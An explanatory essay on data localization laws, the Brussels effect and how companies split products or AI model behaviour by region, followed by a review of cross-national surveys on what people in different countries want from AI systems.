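Governments can also bargain over thresholds and commercial advantages. In 2022 a Chinese company needed a security assessment if it had exported data on 100,000 people in the preceding year. The threshold for non-sensitive data is now a million people, and companies in free trade zones have to use one of the three routes only for data on a published list. China made these changes on its own for economic reasons, which suggests that other governments could obtain similar changes in trade talks.

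By November 2022, 27 trade agreements involving 32 countries had provisions against data localization. Australia had signed nine of them, as many as any other country, and still kept its health records at home. Most of the agreements allow exceptions for legitimate public policy. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asia-Pacific agreement, lets each government judge whether its own measure is legitimate, which leaves the other members little to enforce.

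Fear of a hostile government is much harder to negotiate away. A country can earn an EU adequacy decision by improving its privacy law, but China could not get off the American list that way, because the list is based on a government's past conduct and the risk that it will exploit the data. The US government would also struggle to verify a Chinese promise not to look at the data. Better relations could end the restrictions, since the Attorney General can remove a country from the list with the agreement of the Secretaries of State and Commerce, but even a well-drafted contract probably could not. Russia's hold over foreign platforms is just as hard to negotiate away, because the penalties get their force from the companies' dependence on the authorities.

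### State power or culture?

The hardest differences to settle in these four countries concern what governments can do with data, or what other governments might do with it. Localization laws also cover much more than personal data. Only 14% of the measures Del Giovane and colleagues found targeted personal data specifically, and business records, financial data, government data and telecommunications data each accounted for nearly as large a share. If different cultural attitudes to privacy were the main cause of these laws, we would expect personal data to dominate. The rules also change faster than cultures do. China raised its thresholds within two years, and the United States began to restrict data exports as its rivalry with China grew.

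There is still a serious case that culture matters. The OECD and WTO themselves say that views on privacy vary significantly across cultures and that regulation differs for this reason. They also distinguish localization from conditions on data transfers, such as those in the GDPR, and these conditions mostly do concern personal data and privacy. Counting only localization measures therefore leaves out the laws in which culture is most likely to matter. Some localization laws also seem designed to protect individuals. New Brunswick lets health data leave Canada if the patient consents, an exception that would make little sense if the province only wanted to control the data.

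A dispute about state power can also be a dispute about values, because how much a government should be allowed to know about its citizens is a moral question as well as a practical one. People who have lived under a secret police may answer it differently from others. The EU's top court also limits surveillance by the EU's own member states, which is hard to explain by those states' interest in power.

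The claim that the hard disagreements are about state power therefore holds up fairly well for rules on where data may go, although the evidence does not rule out culture as one reason why people trust some governments and not others. The claim is harder to apply to rules on what people may say about each other. The German, Californian and Japanese courts disagreed about old convictions, which localization laws do not address. An AI company could store all its Russian users' conversations in Moscow without changing any of its chatbot's answers.

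## Do global companies apply the strictest rule everywhere or split their products by region?

A company whose customers live under different laws can follow the strictest law everywhere, offer a different version of its product in each region, or leave the countries whose rules cost it too much. If enough large companies follow the strictest law everywhere, one government's rule spreads around the world without a treaty, an adequacy decision or a certificate.

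In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this process after the city where the EU makes most of its laws. She argued that only the EU could regulate world markets by itself in fields including privacy, competition, health and the environment.

### When a European rule becomes a global one

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, set out five conditions for the Brussels effect and gave examples of where each one fails.

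| Condition | Why it matters | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Foreign companies would rather comply than lose their European customers | American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its rules on recycling cars hardly affected them |
| The capacity to regulate | Officials can write workable rules and shut out companies that break them | Fast-growing Asian economies still lacked experienced regulators |
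| A preference for strict rules | Only the strictest rule can override the others | Member states disagree about corporate tax, so the EU has no strict common rate |
| Targets that cannot move | Consumers stay in Europe when its rules get stricter | Traders could avoid an EU tax on financial transactions by moving their business abroad |
| Products that are hard to split | One version for everyone is cheaper or easier | Film distributors sell DVDs with different region codes |

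The first four conditions explain why foreign companies obey the EU in Europe. Companies extend its rules to customers elsewhere only if their products are also hard to split by region. Sometimes the difficulty is legal. In 2001 the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which American authorities had already cleared. Both companies were American, but they could not merge in one market and stay separate in another. More often the difficulty is cost, as when Dow Chemical decided to make all its products comply with the EU's chemicals law rather than run two kinds of production.

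Bradford gave Google as an example of a technical difficulty. The company could not easily isolate the data it collected in Europe, so it changed its practices worldwide to meet European privacy standards. She added that new technology might later let companies separate what they previously could not.

The Brussels effect is called de facto when companies change their conduct abroad while the law there stays the same, and de jure when other governments copy the EU's rules. In Bradford's account, the de facto effect often leads to the de jure one, because exporters that already meet the EU's standard lobby their own governments to impose it on competitors at home. China's privacy law does not fit this pattern well, because Li and Chen found little reason to think that companies had pushed for it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adds that a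 government may also adopt similar rules because it considers the EU's text a good blueprint or because the EU rewards it for doing so.

Some critics call the Brussels effect regulatory imperialism. Bradford replies that the EU mostly wanted common rules for its own market, and that its influence abroad was largely a by-product. That is a reasonable answer to the charge about motives, but Brazilians and Americans still live with rules they had no vote on. The same complaint applies to a behaviour specification written by a company in San Francisco.

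### The company's choice as an inequality

Suppose a company has already decided to obey a strict EU rule in Europe. To decide what to do elsewhere, it can compare two yearly amounts. D is the cost of running separate versions, which includes building and testing the second version, working out which users should get it, and any fines or bad publicity that follow from mistakes. L is the profit the company loses if it applies the strict rule to people the rule does not cover. It should apply the rule everywhere if

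D > L

L is roughly the number of users outside the EU multiplied by the loss per user. A hypothetical app has 80 million users outside the EU and is subject to two EU rules. The first requires the app to erase all the data of anyone who closes their account. To treat users outside the EU differently, the company would need two databases and two sets of backups. The second rule requires the app to ask people before it tracks them for advertising. The company can limit this rule to the EU just by checking where a user is before deciding whether to ask.

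| Invented figures, per year | Erasing closed accounts | Asking before tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of separate versions (D) | €12 million | €1 million |
| Loss per user outside the EU | €0.05 | €0.50 |
| Total loss outside the EU (L) | 80 million × €0.05 = €4 million | 80 million × €0.50 = €40 million |
| Cheaper choice | One rule everywhere, which saves €8 million | Separate versions, which save €39 million |

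So the same company could apply one EU rule worldwide and the other only in Europe. Its choice also depends on how many users it has abroad, because L grows with that number while D is mostly fixed. If the app had 300 million users outside the EU, applying the erasure rule to them would cost €15 million, and splitting the product on that rule would be cheaper too. A large European market gives a company a reason to comply there, but the more users it has elsewhere, the more it saves by limiting compliance to Europe.

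L can also be negative, which means the company gains by applying the strict rule everywhere, even if a second version would cost almost nothing. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that customers abroad may take compliance with EU law as a sign of quality, and that journalists and a company's own staff may object to a double standard.

A company can apply the strictest rule everywhere only when one rule is stricter than the other. If one country makes a company delete its records after a month and another makes it keep them for a year, no single version of its product can satisfy both, so the company has to split the product or leave one of the countries.

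### The same websites seen from ten countries

Consent to online tracking is a good test because Europe's rules are strict and websites can easily estimate a visitor's location. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) measured what websites do by opening them automatically in January 2025 from rented servers in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain and California.

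From each country, the researchers visited the same 525 globally popular sites, all with addresses ending in ".com", and 525 sites popular in that country, which they identified by endings such as ".de" for Germany. For the United States, they used the ".com" sites for both lists. Their software watched each site for 60 seconds without clicking on anything and counted connections to known trackers, meaning outside companies that handle advertising, visitor statistics or links to social networks. Repeated connections to the same tracker for the same purpose counted once.

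Yu and colleagues compared the 420 sites on the common list that loaded in all ten countries. These sites made an average of 4.8 tracker connections when opened from Germany or Spain, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 they made when opened from the other eight countries. California had the most, with 11.7, followed by Australia with 11.2. Both let companies track people until they object. Since the sites were the same, they or their advertising partners were evidently treating visitors differently by location.

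Yu and colleagues also looked at screenshots to see which sites displayed a consent banner.

| Where the site displayed a banner | Sites out of 420 |
|---|---|
| All ten countries | 119 |
| Only Germany and Spain | 68 |
| Another pair of countries | 4 |
| Exactly three countries, nearly always including Germany and Spain | 40 |
| One country, or four to nine | 92 |
| None | 97 |

The 119 sites that displayed a banner everywhere make up 28% of the total, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a moderate Brussels effect. But they think EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield". It protects people in the EU, and many companies do not extend that protection to anyone else.

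Cost plausibly explains why websites treat visitors differently by region. Advertising pays for much of the web, so a site that stopped tracking people everywhere could lose a lot of money. Treating regions separately is cheap, partly because websites can buy ready-made software to do it. In almost a quarter of visits to the 420 sites, the site contacted a location service run by OneTrust, a company that sells consent software.

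The 28% probably overstates how many sites treat everyone alike. The study counted any visible notice about data collection as a banner, and privacy laws outside the EU generally require some notice too, so a site might display one in São Paulo because of Brazilian law. A banner also doesn't necessarily stop tracking. On 36 of the common sites, the researchers compared accepting tracking with doing nothing. Doing nothing reduced tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but only 21.1% in California.

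The lists of popular local sites varied much more, averaging 0.9 tracker connections in Germany and 14.1 in Australia. South Korea requires opt-in consent, much like the EU, but only 1.8% of its popular local sites displayed a banner, and about three-quarters connected to at least one tracker. Yu and colleagues suspect that many sites do not comply and think enforcement explains the difference. By March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, for using data without a valid legal ground. But the lack of banners does not prove heavy tracking, since Korean sites averaged about as few tracker connections as Spanish ones.

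The study shows that tracking differs by country, but it cannot prove that the law is the cause. Germany and Spain both have active regulators, so the results might differ in a member state with a weaker one. The visits came from servers in data centres, which are not typical visitors. The software counted only the connections made when a site first loaded and did not record what the trackers did with the data. Google funded the research through an academic grant programme, although a finding that strict laws reduce tracking does little to serve its interests.

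The study's main limitation as a test of the Brussels effect is that it compares places at a single time. If the GDPR had led websites to reduce tracking everywhere in 2018, the reduction would appear in all ten countries and the comparison would not reveal it. In older research reviewed by Yu and colleagues, websites reduced their connections to outside technology providers after the GDPR took effect, including sites intended for people outside the EU. That research describes an earlier web, but it suggests that EU law may have had more influence abroad than the 2025 figures alone indicate.

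### Google and the French regulator

Tracking is easy to regulate by location because the visitor is also the person whose privacy is at stake. A website can protect people in Munich by not tracking visitors there. Search engines are harder to regulate this way because someone in Los Angeles can look up a person who lives in Munich.

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. Google granted such requests on its European sites, such as google.fr, but anyone in Paris could still find the links on google.com. France's data protection authority, CNIL, argued that only a worldwide rule could protect the person who made the request, and in May 2015 it ordered Google to remove the links from every version of its search engine. Google later offered to hide them from anyone who appeared to be searching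 from the person's home country, whichever version they used. CNIL thought this was insufficient and fined the company €100,000 in March 2016. Google challenged the fine before France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, which referred the question of worldwide removal to the CJEU.

The CJEU ruled in *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019) that Google had to remove the links across the EU but not worldwide. The court accepted that worldwide removal would protect people best, because a link seen abroad can still harm someone in the EU. It thought EU lawmakers could require worldwide removal but found no sign that they had chosen to.

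The GDPR balances privacy against the public's access to information within the EU. Many other countries strike that balance differently or do not recognise a right to have links removed. EU law gives national regulators a procedure for reaching a joint decision that applies across the member states, but no such procedure for search results shown outside the EU. The court declined to impose the EU's values on other countries by interpretation when lawmakers had not done so, but it did not consider those values unsuitable for them.

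The ruling made geofencing easier for companies because it did not require a perfect block. Google had to use measures that prevented people in the EU from finding the links or at least "seriously discouraged" them. By then, Google was already choosing which national version to display based on the user's apparent location rather than the address they typed. Five years after Bradford cited Google as a company that struggled to separate its European business, it could routinely separate its search results, though not necessarily its data storage.

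The judgment left two questions open. The court said that links should normally disappear in all member states, but it acknowledged that the public's interest in the information could vary between them. It also said that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal, so a national authority can still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information under national standards. Business Recorder (2019) reported that CNIL immediately drew attention to this point.

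*Annulment of CNIL's demand that Google apply de-referencing* (Blocman, 2020) reports that the Conseil d'État annulled CNIL's fine against Google in March 2020. CNIL had not weighed the right to privacy against freedom of information before fining Google, and no legislation allowed it to order the removal of links outside the EU.

The European compromise only partly protects the neighbour with an old conviction. A chatbot could withhold the name from users in Munich but give it to a cousin, a journalist or an employer in Los Angeles, who could send it back to Munich. A developer that wanted to protect the neighbour from everyone would need one rule for all its users.

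### What it costs to make an AI model vary by region

According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the cost of splitting an AI product depends on when its versions "fork", or separate. An early fork, such as training the versions on different data, makes the company repeat most of its later work. A late fork can be very cheap. In their example, Tesla used a software update to limit its driver assistance system in Europe when the rules there changed, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

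The same distinction applies to the ways in which a developer can put a behaviour specification into effect.

| Where the versions separate | What the company has to duplicate | What kind of rule it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | Data collection, the training run and all later testing | Limits on what a model may learn from |
| Fine-tuning | A shorter training run, testing and the running of two models | Habits of judgement or tone that affect many answers |
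| System prompt | A written instruction and its testing | A rule that fits into a few sentences |
| Filter | Separate software and its upkeep | A narrow ban, such as one on a particular name |
| Screen display | A line of text or a button | A notice that the user is talking to an AI system |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country forbids chatbots to discuss old convictions, and that a developer has 500 million users elsewhere. Applying the ban to everyone would cost the developer €0.02 a year for each user elsewhere, or €10 million a year in total. If the developer needed a separately trained model for that country, at €60 million a year, it would rather apply the ban everywhere. If a €1 million filter were enough, it would rather split the product. The developer's choice therefore depends on which technical method it can use to comply in that country alone.

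A strict rule will tend to stay in the country that made it if a filter works well enough, and is more likely to spread if developers can meet it only through training. It is often hard to tell in advance which rules a filter can handle. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, how far developers can shape a general model by fine-tuning it or filtering its outputs is largely an empirical question. A filter can catch a name, but it is less suited to a rule such as "treat people who have served their sentence fairly", which might affect a reference letter, a short story or advice to a landlord.

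Methods that are easy to use for a few rules also become harder to use for many. A developer with 15 special rules in each of 20 countries would have to retest 300 rules whenever it released a new model. Some of the rules would interfere with others, and a filter on one person's name would also block harmless questions about everyone who shares it.

The developer must also know where its users are. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap, since a company could check the user's IP address or ask. They thought regulators would probably accept a good-faith effort, much as the CJEU had done for search results. The cost would rise if regulators punished every mistake. It could also rise when people use the model through another company's product, because the developer may then see only the location of that company's server.

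Data localization can make it cheaper to split a product by region. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a uniform product has less advantage for a company that already has to keep one country's data in a separate system. For example, a developer that has paid for a separate system to comply with Russia's data storage law may find it easier to make its product behave differently there.

### A forecast from 2022 and what happened next

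Siegmann and Anderljung published their analysis in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT and about two years before the EU passed its AI Act. They tentatively expected parts of the Act to have a de facto Brussels effect, especially on large American companies whose systems it classified as high-risk. They considered medical devices a strong candidate because manufacturers tend to sell one version worldwide and would have to repeat expensive safety studies for a second. They also thought companies might apply EU rules outside the EU to some hiring software and general-purpose models. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and most government uses because those markets were already regional.

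They also thought requirements on accuracy, robustness and documentation were fairly likely to spread, since a company that had improved a model for Europe would have little reason to sell a worse one elsewhere. They saw only a modest chance that the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system would spread, because a company can show that notice only to Europeans. Engler, an analyst they cite, expected the Act to have global impact but only a limited Brussels effect.

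The main part of the forecast remains untested because the EU postponed the rules it depends on. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier a new regulation moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* (2026). CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, but they include the kind of notice that companies can most easily confine to Europe, so they are a poor test of whether the costlier duties will spread.

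The delay also bears on Bradford's condition that a government must want strict rules. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* mentions a Reuters report that the European Commission proposed the delay after pressure from large technology companies. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules. The same article notes that the pressure had supporters in the Commission and the member states, so it is hard to tell how much came from outside. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned that postponing the Act would weaken the EU's influence over global AI rules, because other countries might go ahead with different approaches.

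Bradford predicted that the main limits on the EU's power would come from within the EU, and that foreign governments could do little to restrain that power. The first prediction looks fairly good, but the second looks weaker because a government that can threaten tariffs has a way to resist EU rules that an individual exporter lacks.

### Was privacy an unusual case?

One objection to this comparison is that the GDPR had advantages that rules on AI behaviour would lack. Governments had a reason to copy it, because a similar law could help their country obtain an adequacy decision. Many of its duties concern storage, security and record-keeping, which customers rarely see, so a company could adopt them everywhere without making its product less attractive. A rule about what a chatbot may say, by contrast, changes the product customers use.

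Personal data is also hard to sort by country. A photograph on a social network might include a German and a Californian, and the company may find it simpler to protect both than to work out which law applies to whom. But a chatbot answers one user at a time, so its developer can more easily vary the answers by country. Privacy laws mostly differ in strictness, whereas governments may make opposite demands about speech. If one country required a chatbot to describe a disputed territory as its own and a neighbouring country required the reverse, the developer would have no strictest rule to apply in both.

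Some features of AI favour uniformity, however. A single trained model serves users in many countries, and a few large companies make the leading models. Siegmann and Anderljung observe that companies in such a market can more easily adopt a strict rule together, since none then loses customers to a laxer rival. They cite the EU code of conduct on illegal hate speech online, which Google, Facebook and other large companies agreed to and applied worldwide. The code was voluntary, so it is weak evidence about rules that companies oppose, but it shows that a European rule on speech can spread.

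On balance, the objection makes it less likely that the strictest law will determine how chatbots behave everywhere. Even in privacy, where the EU had those advantages, Yu and colleagues found that websites tracked people outside Europe about twice as much as people inside it. Developers will probably be at least as willing to split their products when they can do it with a filter. The behaviour that stays the same everywhere will mostly be what they train into their models, and they may choose it for reasons largely unrelated to any country's law.

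## How far do people in different countries disagree about what AI should do?

A developer that trains its model to behave the same way everywhere will satisfy more people if users in different countries want roughly the same thing. Privacy laws are a poor guide to whether they do, because governments wrote them, often for their own purposes. Researchers and AI companies have recently begun to ask people directly, for instance by having them choose between several chatbot answers.

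Such studies can measure how much countries disagree with each other, how much people within a country disagree, and how closely models' behaviour matches what people want. These are easy to confuse. Suppose two people in Los Angeles and two in Munich rate, from 0 to 10, how readily a chatbot should tell users about a neighbour's old conviction.

| | One resident | Another resident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
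| Los Angeles | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Munich | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The average of all four ratings is 6. The usual measure of total disagreement is the sum of each rating's squared distance from that average, which is 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20. If everyone held the average view of their own city, the ratings would be 7, 7, 5 and 5, and the sum would be 4. Country therefore explains 4/20 = 20% of the variation, and the other 80% is disagreement between people in the same city. The gap between people and models is a separate matter. A chatbot that behaved like a 9 would suit one of the four people. Moving it to 6 would bring it closer to the other three, but the difference between the cities would stay the same.

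Differences between countries can matter even when they explain little of the variation in people's views. If 45% of people in one country and 55% in another want chatbots to reveal old criminal convictions, country explains only 1% of the variation, but the majorities are on opposite sides.

### From self-driving cars to chatbots

In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, online volunteers chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. They made about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries and territories. People nearly everywhere preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer, but regions differed in how strongly they favoured the young over the old. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic created GlobalOpinionQA, which puts questions from international opinion surveys to a language model. The model's answers were usually closest to those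 of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Neither project surveyed people about how a chatbot should behave.

PRISM, a dataset from 2024, includes short instructions for an imaginary AI model, written by 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these instructions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value appeared in more than 23%. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources or the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted facts, including ones that others might find offensive.

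Region made a modest difference. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness, while people with a graduate degree were 11 points more likely. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for many such differences without predicting any in advance, so a few may be due to chance. People wrote only two to five sentences each, and those who left truthfulness out may have taken it for granted.

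### The same requests in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), with samples that matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region. They prepared 60 everyday requests, such as help with talking to one's mother or a toast for a wedding. Each participant saw 20 of these requests and chose a favourite from four possible answers to each.

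One of the four answers was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3. The others differed in the values they expressed, mostly along two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression. For example, a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might prefer comfort from their faith or purely secular advice.

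People within each country differed widely in their preferences, but the spread looked much the same in all five countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the requests in their study were ordinary and non-political. The two scales explain large differences between countries when surveys ask about God, abortion or national pride. The result is therefore good evidence that people in different countries want similar things from everyday help, but weak evidence about more contested subjects.

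The main analysis also leaves out the cases where people chose Llama's default answer, and how often they did so differed by country. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Someone picking at random would choose it 25% of the time. So the default answer suited Americans much better than Indians, even though the two groups' other choices expressed a similar range of values.

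Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of participants had preferences within the range the models covered. The calculation probably overstates the gap, because it ignores the many times people preferred Llama's default, which usually expressed those same values. The other 59% therefore did not necessarily dislike the models' answers. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier.

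The models could give more varied answers but rarely did so by default. When the researchers told a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Developers can use the dataset to train models on a wider range of preferences.

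### How much of the disagreement country explains

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, give the fullest estimate of the share that country explains. They used the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to survey questions about values and opinions. They put the same questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and scored how well each person matched each model:

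score for one question = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of possible answers)

If a person answers 5 on a five-point scale and the model answers 3, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's overall score is the average across all questions. Country alone explained 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model, and 15% to 22% for most models. Together, 15 social characteristics, including age, education, income and religion, explained no more than country did. Country and social characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained.

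These scores measure how closely people's answers match models' answers to questions about life and politics, not about AI. They can also hide disagreement between people. If the model answers 3, a person who answers 1 and a person who answers 5 get the same score, even though they strongly disagree with each other.

Three other surveys were about AI itself, and their published results allow a rough calculation of the same share. The first is Zhang and colleagues' study. The second, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), had people in ten countries talk to a chatbot and rate how humanlike it seemed. The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The third, *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues,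 2026), surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries on whether AI tools should never represent some aspects of their culture.

| What the study measured | Places compared | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Match between people's opinions and a model's | 30 countries | 7% to 28% |
| How humanlike a chatbot seems | Two groups of countries | About 7% |
| Whether people chose Llama's default answer | Five countries | About 3% |
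| Whether AI should never represent some aspects of one's culture | 13 countries | About 1% |

The first figure is higher partly because it averages answers to dozens of questions, which reduces the effect of random variation in any single answer. The 3% in the third row corresponds to the gap between 61% of Americans and 35% of Indians, a difference that would probably matter to a company selling chatbots in both countries.

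Psychologists have argued for years about whether nations or individuals matter more for values. Fischer and Schwartz found that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argue that nations are powerful cultural units. Wightman and colleagues' results fit both views, because a developer can learn more about what someone thinks from their country than from their age or income, but most of what they think remains unknown. For most of the models, country explained much less about abstract values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or security.

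### Whose opinions the models match

In Wightman and colleagues' study, the models' answers matched Swedes' views best and Bulgarians' worst, and adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics barely narrowed the gap. Within Europe, the answers matched the views of richer and better-educated people better than those of poorer people, and the views of Protestants better than those of Muslims. A model can therefore fit a country's average well and still be a poor match for many people there.

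*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that language models consistently matched public opinion poorly in Bangladesh, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Myanmar. The models were fairly similar to each other, so users there would gain little by switching. Locally developed models may not solve the problem either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models with people from both countries and concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models.

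A developer might try to close the gap by telling the model which country the user is in. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how models choose when a cultural norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. Naming a different country shifted the models' behaviour by 7.8%, against 1% for a different age and 0.7% for a different gender. But people in five countries agreed with one another least when judging such conflicts in their own culture. Outsiders may share a simple picture of a country that its residents do not recognise. The models could match the majority's choice but reflected the spread of opinion poorly, with a correlation of 0.24 at best, where 1 would be a perfect match.

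Models' answers about cultural differences are also less accurate than their fluency suggests. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared models with a survey carried out at 125 sites around the world. The models understated how much societies differ and got some of the differences wrong, so asking a model what Nigerians consider polite can't replace asking Nigerians.

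### Where people agree and where they do not

The evidence is uneven, but it allows a rough ranking of topics.

| Topic | Agreement among people | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, including about uncertainty | Broad, with different ideas of truth | Apparently modest |
| Asking permission before risky actions | Broad | Little evidence |
| Keeping people from danger | Broad in principle, with disputes over refusals | Little evidence |
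| Religion and tradition | Widely considered sensitive | People name different things |
| Companionship and humanlike behaviour | Divided | Clear in several surveys |
| Political opinions | Divided | Little evidence |
| Sexual and graphic content | Often at odds with OpenAI's rules | Little evidence |
| Private individuals | Hardly studied | Hardly studied |

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) studied public opinion on the company's Model Spec by surveying about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of at least five requests on sensitive subjects. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism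 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. If it counts pairs of answers, choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that the model that applied the Spec had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, so its answers may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the text. OpenAI gave no figures by country, so agreement could have been far lower than average in some countries.

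People also broadly agree that an AI system should ask before it does anything important. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs a regular international survey called Global Dialogues. In the sixth round, about eight in ten of just over 1,000 participants wanted systems to ask permission in matters such as money or medical care, even if that made them slower (*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*). Participants in Asia put more trust in AI companies, and those in Europe put more trust in public institutions, so they may want different organisations to supervise the same behaviour.

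It is harder to judge how far people disagree about dangerous help, because the evidence is indirect. In PRISM, 329 people mentioned protecting people from danger. None opposed it, and ten had mixed views. People were more divided over guardrails, the limits that developers place on what a model may say. Of those who mentioned them, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, often as censorship. One person with suicidal thoughts, who had found a frank book about suicide helpful, resented a chatbot's refusal to rehearse a painful conversation with a parent. People who agree that a model should prevent harm can therefore still disagree about which answers are harmful.

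People disagree more openly about whether AI should behave like a human. Among PRISM participants who brought this up, 57% wanted it and 33% did not. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, found that 54% consider AI companions acceptable for lonely people but only 17% accept AI as a romantic partner. It also found that 73% wanted to discourage children from becoming attached to AI.

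*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) asked people in seven countries about using AI for emotional support. Those in the UK and the United States were clearly more positive than those in mainland Europe. The Dutch were the least positive, while Germany, France and Spain did not differ significantly from one another. In *CompanionSim* (2026), Nigerians found chatbots more likable and humanlike than Americans did. But making a chatbot behave more like a companion changed ratings in a four-country sample in much the same way as in the United States. People in different countries may therefore differ in how warmly they view AI but react similarly when its behaviour changes.

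People often agree that AI should not be politically biased but disagree about what counts as bias. In PRISM, 18% objected to models that are biased or try to influence users, but some blamed a Western or "white male eurocentric" bias and others a "woke/liberal" one. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that people on opposite sides of an issue, even a very contentious one, could approve of the same answer, though average approval on each side rarely exceeded 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal. People in the same country can disagree in these ways, so a separate political default for each country would not settle the dispute.

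A shared concern, such as religion, can lead to different rules in different places. In a survey by van Liemt and colleagues at Google, the share of participants who wanted AI never to represent some part of their culture ranged from 23% in Mexico to 42% in the United Arab Emirates, excluding Cameroon (43%), which had only 56 participants. Participants in every country mentioned religion and tradition. Some Germans also named Hitler, some Americans slavery, and some Brazilians the commercial use of samba and Carnival. A rule such as "treat sacred things with care" might win support in all 13 countries, but agreeing on a worldwide list of sacred things would be much harder. The right to erasure follows a similar pattern in privacy law.

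### Information about private people

These surveys are little help with the case of the neighbour's old conviction. Only 41 of PRISM's 1,500 participants mentioned privacy. In van Liemt and colleagues' survey, one German participant wanted AI never to depict people, because of fake images, and a Japanese participant objected to content about relationships between specific people, but nobody asked them about facts that are true and public.

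Researchers have tested whether models follow privacy norms, but mostly American ones. *PrivacyLens* (2024) turns a norm into a realistic task, such as writing a message for a user, and checks whether the model reveals information it should withhold. The norms in its main dataset came from the United States. To extend the test, the researchers searched CultureBank, a large collection of cultural customs, for entries about privacy, such as the custom in Jewish communities of keeping a pregnancy private. They found only 24 usable entries, which is far too few to compare countries.

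Even a good survey of preferences would be an incomplete guide to privacy norms. *Position* (2025), a critique of such tests, argues that preferences collected from a crowd are not the same as norms. A norm may protect a minority by keeping private what most people would like to know. In the neighbour's case, the user who asks about the conviction and the person who committed the crime want opposite things, and a survey of chatbot users mostly counts people in the user's position.

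### What the weaknesses of these surveys mean

Most of the samples probably make countries look more alike than they are. OpenAI required its participants to read English, PRISM used English-speaking online workers, and van Liemt and colleagues recruited online. A Kenyan who reads English and does paid surveys may have more in common with an American who does the same than with a Kenyan farmer. Recruiting more people would not by itself solve this. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews in 159 countries and 70 languages, but everyone interviewed already used Claude and chose to take part.

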